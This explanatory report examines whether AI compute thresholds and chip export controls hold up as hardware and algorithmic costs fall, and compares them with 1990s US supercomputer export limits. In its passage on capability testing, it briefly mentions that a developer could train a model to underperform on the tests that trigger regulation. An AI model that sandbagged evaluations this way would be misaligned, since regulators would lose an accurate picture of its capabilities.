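# Can compute-based AI controls survive rapidly falling hardware and algorithmic costs?

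## What do compute-based controls on AI restrict?

Compute-based controls are laws and trade rules that govern artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, or "compute". There are two main kinds. Training-compute thresholds put legal duties on developers who train a model using more than a set amount of computation. Chip export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling the fastest AI chips to certain countries or buyers. The European Union, California and New York have written thresholds into law, and the United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022.

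AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Legislators worried about the harmful uses have to decide which models deserve attention, out of a very large number that are mostly harmless. Compute is a quantity they can write into a statute to make that distinction.

### What the numbers count

The laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training a large model takes so many that the laws use powers of ten, and 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's performance the car's speed. People do mix up the two units. For example,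 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's 2026 comparison of AI laws, gives the unit of the thresholds as operations per second.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 A100s running for a week, or about 4,000 running for three months. A threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's rated speed, so they would need more chips than this.

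Training uses a large body of data to adjust a model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. The first and longest run, called pre-training, uses broad data. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes far less compute than training, but a popular model gives so many answers that its total inference compute can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

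Legal thresholds apply to training compute, but laws differ in what they include. The EU counts all the compute a developer uses to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. California and New York count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning in 2024 usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

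### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute as a point of control. It starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. People can give away copies of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model and keep the original, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Only a few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips: design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. A government with influence over those companies can therefore affect the supply of chips.

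Compute is also useful to legislatures because developers can calculate it before training starts. They plan expensive runs carefully and can work out the total compute from the model's design and the amount of data. Afterwards, an outsider can check the figure without learning the model's design or seeing its data, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

Tests of a model's capabilities track danger more closely than compute does, but they come later and are less conclusive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the difficulties: evaluators who use different methods reach different results, it is far easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation.

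Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024 and a 10^26 run about $70 million. They assumed a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and they left out salaries and all computing beyond the final run. Most universities and small firms cannot afford even these sums, so a high threshold spares them the paperwork without a written exemption.

Compute-based controls depend on a link between compute and risk. The basis for that link is scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors as their training compute grows. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. Some dangerous systems need very little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a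 drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A general threshold set for the largest language models would not cover such a tool.

### The thresholds in December 2026

One executive order and three laws have shaped the debate. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first to contain a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024. California then passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in almost the same words as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026).

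| Instrument | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
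| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Incident reports within 72 hours. Developers above the same revenue line must publish a safety framework and file a disclosure statement with the state | Law since December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

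The European compute threshold is the lowest and has the strongest enforcement powers behind it. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its market access and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Other parts of the act have yet to take effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, records amendments made this year and gives 2028 as the date for full effect.

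In the United States, the compute threshold remained in use after the order that introduced it ended. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). Illinois passed a law modelled on both in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first to require independent safety audits.

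The future of these state laws is uncertain. CSIS notes that an executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. But on 18 November 2026, California's Governor Newsom proposed mandatory outside oversight of developers and an emergency power to shut AI systems down. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider push by the state.

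None of the four instruments sets a maximum size for a model. A company that crosses a compute threshold may keep training if it meets its duties.

### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict access to hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips above a certain performance to China. The rules single out particular companies as well as countries, so whether a sale needs a licence depends on both the chip and the buyer. The performance limit applies to each chip, whereas a training threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training. A buyer who can get only slower chips can therefore still reach 10^26 FLOP by running more of them for longer. The controls make this slower and more expensive, and how much that matters depends on how much compute the buyer's goal requires.

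### Filter, denial and monitor

It helps to separate three jobs that compute-based controls do, because falling costs affect each of them differently.

The first job of a compute threshold is to filter for the models or developers that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler argue that this is the only job a training threshold should have. In their scheme, a regulator uses compute to choose which models to examine, then uses the findings to decide what the developer must do about them. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. A filter can miss models that matter or include models that do not. A regulator can tolerate some errors of both kinds and adjust the threshold when they grow too large.

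Denial is more ambitious because it aims to prevent a rival from having a capability at all, or at least to delay it. Chip export controls are the main example. Adjusting a compute threshold is not enough here, because the outcome depends on what the rival can achieve with the chips it already has, can make itself or can buy elsewhere. If a capability comes to need a tenth of the compute, an embargo that once blocked it may no longer do so, even with perfect enforcement. Domestic law may also come to include denial. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

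Monitoring controls let a government see who is training what. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report planned training runs above the threshold and the possession of very large computing clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department towards know-your-customer rules, under which American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign clients. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. Governments lose sight of training runs once they are small enough to pass for ordinary computing, but can still see the largest data centres, however cheap computation becomes.

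One rule often serves several purposes. A compute threshold with a filing requirement both selects which AI projects are regulated and lets the government monitor them. Export licensing denies chips to some buyers, and the government also learns from the applications who wants them. A control can therefore fail at its announced purpose and still be worth keeping for another.

### A fixed number and a falling cost

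Falling costs are a problem for all of these rules because the law fixes their numerical thresholds. Hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, has doubled about every two years for AI chips. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, has been even faster.

Cheaper chips are a reason to raise a compute threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP because only a handful of rich companies can afford to cross it, and because models below it seem safe. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will in time be able to cross it, and the law will burden firms the legislature meant to leave alone. Better algorithms mean that a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can come to match one that originally worried the legislature. Heim and Koessler conclude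 that the direction in which a threshold should move "is not obvious". Export controls don't face this tension, because both trends help the buyer whom the control is meant to hold back.

Legislators anticipated at least part of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned around the time he vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised the state to plan for replacing the metric itself if necessary. The findings in California's SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definition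 of a frontier model every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The current threshold, 10^26, is the one the Biden order set in October 2023, when it was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

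## How fast is the cost of a given AI capability falling?

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in computing in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this example and sets out a simple model of falling training costs. The model separates the effect of cheaper hardware from that of better algorithms, and explains why large developers gain from the fall as well as small ones.

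### The access effect and the performance effect

The model starts with i, the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts that money into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p, which is something measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. Put together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

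Over time, a dollar buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces a better model. Pilz and colleagues assume that a developer has enough data and skilled engineers.

As hardware and algorithmic efficiency (f_h and f_a) rise, matching an existing model's performance takes a smaller investment i, so more people can afford to do it. This is the access effect. A developer that invests the same i each year also gets higher performance p each time, which is the performance effect. The two effects always occur together because rising efficiency shifts the whole curve of performance against spending up and to the left.

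The largest spenders reach new capabilities first because, at any given date, more money buys more performance. A developer with $100 million can train a model with a new capability as soon as the price drops to $100 million. A developer with $1 million has to wait for the price to drop another hundredfold, and by then the larger budget buys something better. If the price falls by a factor of g each year, the wait is log(100)/log(g) years. That is 3.3 years if the price falls fourfold a year, and two years if it falls tenfold.

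The biggest developers' lead can shrink where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have scored above 99% since the early 2000s, so more spending can barely improve them. In most of AI, though, the biggest developers have raised their spending much faster than everyone else and have kept some of their methods secret, both of which widen the gap. A developer can also close the gap by publishing its model's parameters, since others then don't have to pay to train the model again.

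### Hardware prices

The two-year doubling time for AI chips, about 1.4x a year, comes from measurements covering 2006 to 2021 that Pilz and colleagues cite. Specialised features, such as support for less precise numbers, raised price-performance by up to another factor of ten, but there is a limit to how much precision a chip can give up.

Price-performance depends on chip prices as well as chip speed, so in a shortage a dollar may buy less computation than it did the year before, even if the newest chips are faster. The measurements stop in 2021, before the boom in demand for AI chips, so they are a weak guide to prices in 2026. The worked example below therefore assumes a slightly lower rate of 1.3x.

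### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, and the main estimates range from about 2x to 60x a year. At 3x a year, reaching the same capability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier.

For some time the standard figure was 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen to about a third each year. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The paper covers only pre-training, and its data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

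Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a more direct method on newer models, released from 2023 to 2025. Scher compared their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests). For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the compute requirement was falling. The weighted average of these rates was 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x for the title, and the median was 16x. After considering other evidence as well, Scher puts the rate at about 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

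Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), a newsletter article for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the published estimates and offers a best guess of 10x progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The guess is meant to include post-training, which the earlier estimates mostly miss. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next. One of his examples suggests a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year, based on comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge.

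The lowest prominent estimate comes from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations to see how much compute each one saved. In the current version of the paper, they estimate algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at about 2.1x a year. Ho's article gives 2.23x, which he calculated from an earlier version.

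In the autumn, estimates of how fast the cost of a given AI capability is falling still differed by a factor of ten between sources, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli examines whether AI research could speed itself up without extra chips. Uncertainty about how fast the cost is falling accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all his other inputs combined.

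The cost of running a model is falling as well. *The Price of Progress*, a study of inference prices cited by Scher, found that the price of a given benchmark score had dropped 5x to 10x a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributed about 3x a year to better algorithms.

### Why the estimates differ

Data are scarce because developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends. Each of Scher's trend lines runs through only two to eight models, and their slopes range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level with, by Scher's estimate, far less compute. The line is so steep because Grok 3 used much more compute than that score required, not because anyone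 made a breakthrough that week.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, used a similar method to check its main results and had the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The paper's more sensible comparisons gave yearly reductions of 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

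Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the result depended on a few inefficient models. When Scher removed the two Shah had named, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah withdrew that claim but still thought the method was unreliable because its answers varied so widely. He agreed that 3x was too low for the cost of catching up with an existing model.

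Statistical models avoid the problem of fitting lines to three points, but they need their own assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the best methods also ran the largest training runs, or the smallest, the estimate would mix the effect of methods with that of compute. Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating.

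The estimates also measure different things. Scher's figure is for catching up to an existing model. A developer doing this already knows that it can be done, can often copy the methods, and may be able to use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer at the frontier has none of these advantages. The rate of catching up governs the access effect, whereas the performance effect depends on how much more the leader can get from its own budget, so one rate can be high while the other is low. Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of 3x to 4x have different explanations, since two are about training and the third is about inference.

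Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pre-training, not the later training that teaches a model to reason. He believes this later training added little compute for most of the models he studied. The figures also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question, so some of the apparent saving in training is a cost shifted to the user. Scher doesn't think the cost of answering matters much for catastrophic risk, because even a long answer is cheap for someone planning serious harm.

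### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, although he thinks that true algorithmic advances have recently begun to matter more. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily and add synthetic data that other models have generated for the purpose.

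In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each period between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. With both changes together, efficiency rose by 1.57x a year.

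That is half the standard figure, and Patel and Han give several reasons why it may be too low. Their runs were too small to benefit from some innovations. They tested the models on fairly easy questions and did not look at synthetic data. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without harm.

Distillation shows that good data can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the smaller model's compute, so they show a saving of more than thirtyfold. They leave out the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have been made without it.

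### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues concluded this while trying to account for the roughly 22,000-fold total gain that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and found that the innovations they tested together cut compute by less than tenfold. Adding other researchers' figures for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

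Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, an older design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend continues up to the size of typical notable training runs in 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold reduction in compute. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributes 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. For someone training at only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

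These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the 352-fold estimate is for runs about 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the historical rate may be a poor guide to how quickly today's models will become cheaper to copy. Developers could switch from LSTMs to transformers only once, so anyone copying a 2026 model will start with a transformer and have to find savings elsewhere. In the paper's example, the efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over a plainer transformer.

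It also means that small developers have gained less than the headline figures suggest. Using the earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing, but only about every 13 months for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the smaller developer's gain came from the switch to transformers. Export controls that limit compute might therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

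### What happens to a $100 million training run

The table shows what these rates would mean for a model that costs $100 million to train today, assuming hardware price-performance improves by 1.3x a year. After three years, the cost is $100 million divided by (1.3 × the algorithmic rate)^3.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Source of the rate | Cost after three years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
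|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware gains alone | $46 million | 17.6 years |
| 1.57x | Patel and Han, small-scale experiments | $12 million | 6.5 years |
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues, experiments and extrapolation | $4.9 million | 4.6 years |
| 3x | The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues | $1.7 million | 3.4 years |
| 10x | Ho, best guess in 2026 | $46,000 | 1.8 years |
| 60x | Scher, weighted average for catching up | $210 | 1.1 years |

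The older figure of 2.23x gives $4.1 million after three years. The two ends of Ho's 80% interval give $5.7 million and about $360, so the uncertainty in this one estimate spans a factor of more than 10,000. Hardware makes much less difference. If a chip shortage halted price-performance gains for three years, every cost in the third column would be 2.2 times as high.

The $210 figure is not a believable forecast. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Three years of progress at 60x a year would cut the compute needed to match a model trained on that budget to about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the smallest models that could pass a low bar on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among those from major developers,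 the one trained with the least compute used about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP and scored 18% after correction for guessing. At 60x a year, matching the $100 million model would take only about a quarter of the compute used to train that 18% model.

There are other reasons for doubt. Scher measured the rate over about two and a half years, during which developers introduced reasoning models. Ho cites an estimate that the first of these gained as much on some tests as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. Developers will not get that gain a second time, and raising 60x to the third power assumes an equally large gain every year. Later models may also score higher partly because developers trained them for the benchmarks or because the questions leaked into the training data.

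The 10x figure has some of the same weaknesses. Ho applies it to GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, and gets a millionfold gain in efficiency. He finds such a large gain hard to reconcile with how similar their designs are. The $46,000 cost also covers only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments, data collection or any stronger model that supplied the training examples.

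The slower rates still imply a steep fall. Even at 1.57x, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in less than seven years, well within the life of an ordinary law.

### Do the largest developers keep their lead?

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the leaders stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually fade even if they keep spending more. They imagine two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000. The "meek" developer never raises its budget, while the leader multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year, in line with the historical growth of the largest training runs. For both, hardware improves by 1.4x a year and algorithms by 2.8x. The meek developer's effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms)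 therefore grows about 3.9x a year, and the leader's grows 14x.

They compare the two by loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text. For a model trained with C operations, their scaling law is:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Only the first term shrinks as C grows, and it shrinks more and more slowly. The leader gets close to the floor early. Extra spending then achieves little, and the meek developer slowly catches up.

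With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than $300 million on a run, and to about 0.01 after twenty. By then the leader's budget would be over $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Its spending would have to level off long before that, which would help the meek developer. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older one, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

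The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the best models at a fixed low price had been catching up quickly with the best models overall. When they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap with the best models looked constant or even seemed to be growing.

A small difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability. For example, very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model can learn arithmetic without its average error changing much. The authors acknowledge this, and they are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by reinforcement learning or from synthetic data, since these models do more than imitate a fixed body of human writing.

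A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) that the gap closes in the long run on any measure that has a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. On a measure with no maximum, it generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. On many common measures it never closes.

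A model's success rate on a short task and the length of task it has an even chance of completing can describe the same ability. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task. It will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and has an even chance of completing a 69-step one. If a better model makes a mistake on only 0.1% of steps, its success rate on the 10-step task rises to 99%, which leaves little room for improvement. But the length of task it has an even chance of completing rises tenfold, to 693 steps, and can keep rising. Users with short tasks will therefore soon be content with a cheap model, while those with long tasks will keep paying for the best. One estimate is that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

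Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and found signs both that access is spreading and that leading developers are staying ahead. At the frontier, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold counting smaller developers as well. The researchers left out reasoning models and had to rely on outsiders' estimates of compute for the largest proprietary models.

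The argument for convergence is also weaker if improvements do not reach everyone equally. *Meek Models* assumes that a developer with $1,000 gets the full 2.8x a year from algorithms, but the experiments on transformers and LSTMs suggest that small training runs gain much less. Developers that keep their methods secret also limit how much others gain. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence still happens eventually if some progress is shared, but they accept that it could take a long time and that the leaders may first pull further ahead.

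The size of the lead matters more for some public safety risks than for others. If a model can already guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, the danger depends much more on how soon many people can afford that model than on whether a better one exists elsewhere. A lead may matter more in cybersecurity, because a defender with a stronger model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers with cheaper models discover them.

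## What happened to speed limits on exported computers?

The United States has restricted computer exports by computing power before. In 1992 the Commerce Department required an export licence for any computer capable of more than 195 million operations a second. Ten years later, the limit for sales to China and Russia was 190 billion operations a second.

The speed limits were a response to military concerns. Fast computers help engineers design aircraft and submarines, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. A country that has already tested nuclear weapons can use simulations to improve them with fewer tests, which makes the work harder to detect. In the early 1990s the limits looked workable because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms had made almost all of them, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.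 Japan, the other main producer, had coordinated its sales with the United States since 1984.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

The controls limited computers by speed, as today's limits on AI chips do, and measured it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The figure was "theoretical" because exporters calculated it from a computer's design instead of testing the machine. It depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or moved data between its parts. A machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

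In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers (Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, 1996). Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland and South Africa, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers and anyone working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy essentially no computers.

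Exporters now had to work out for themselves which limit applied to a customer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that distinguishing civilian from military buyers in China could require information that only the government had. According to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined the maximum, $8.5 million.

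Congress tightened the procedure in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and had to apply for a licence if a government department objected within ten days. Officials also had to visit the computers after delivery. A visit could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used. The Chinese government decided when visits in China took place, and by early 2002 more than 700 were outstanding.

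The same law required the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the limit. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, all potential military uses of the computers, and what those uses would mean for national security.

### A thousandfold rise in ten years

The limit for Tier 3 countries rose as follows, with the earlier general limits included for comparison.

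| Date of change or announcement | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS (before the tiers) |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (before the tiers) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
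| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit doubled about once a year over the whole period. McLoughlin and Fergusson estimated that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rule, many of them would have needed a licence to be exported to any buyer in China.

The government set the limits by forecasting which computers manufacturers would soon sell in large numbers. In 1996 officials expected 7,000-MTOPS computers to be widely available within two years, and planned to review the limit every 18 to 24 months. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so they set the limit just above that, at 28,000.

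The 2002 increase followed a letter from a coalition of American computer companies. The reference machine was a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. Each Itanium ran at 6,500 MTOPS, only slightly faster than the 6,100-MTOPS chip that officials had expected for late 2000. The limit rose nearly sevenfold in 17 months mainly because officials were now considering a computer with 32 processors, rather than four or eight as in 2000.

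The government was also losing control of fast computing because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster and split a problem between them. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, more than twice the limit the president set the following year. One Indian computing centre advertised a cluster design even though it was on the US list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes. GAO concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that licensing individual machines could not stop countries of concern from reaching higher speeds with clusters.

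Clusters had drawbacks, though. Staff at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its owners had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters performed worse overall than the complete systems American firms sold. Other officials in the department thought clustering had made all the controls ineffective. The State Department accepted that a few kinds of calculation ran badly on clusters, but said that most ran well and that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing software for them.

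### The dispute over evidence

The 1996 relaxation drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the study, which treated a computer as uncontrollable once tracking it cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. Whether a computer reached that point depended on its power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether it sold them directly or through resellers. The researchers expected that after a model had been on open sale for about two years, owners would start replacing their machines and the manufacturer would lose track of the old ones.

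On this basis, Goodman and his colleagues judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They also found that many American national security programmes used computers of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above. So in 1996 it still seemed possible to set a limit above the computers that nobody could track and below many of those that mattered most to the military. This was no longer possible once mass-market computers passed 10,000 MTOPS.

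GAO's 1998 review found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable. The study included no estimate of the cost of tracking computers, and it put the point at which tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. The Commerce and Defense Departments had also asked for an assessment of how well particular countries could use fast computers for military purposes. The study did not include one because the US government did not systematically collect the necessary information, and it recommended that the government start.

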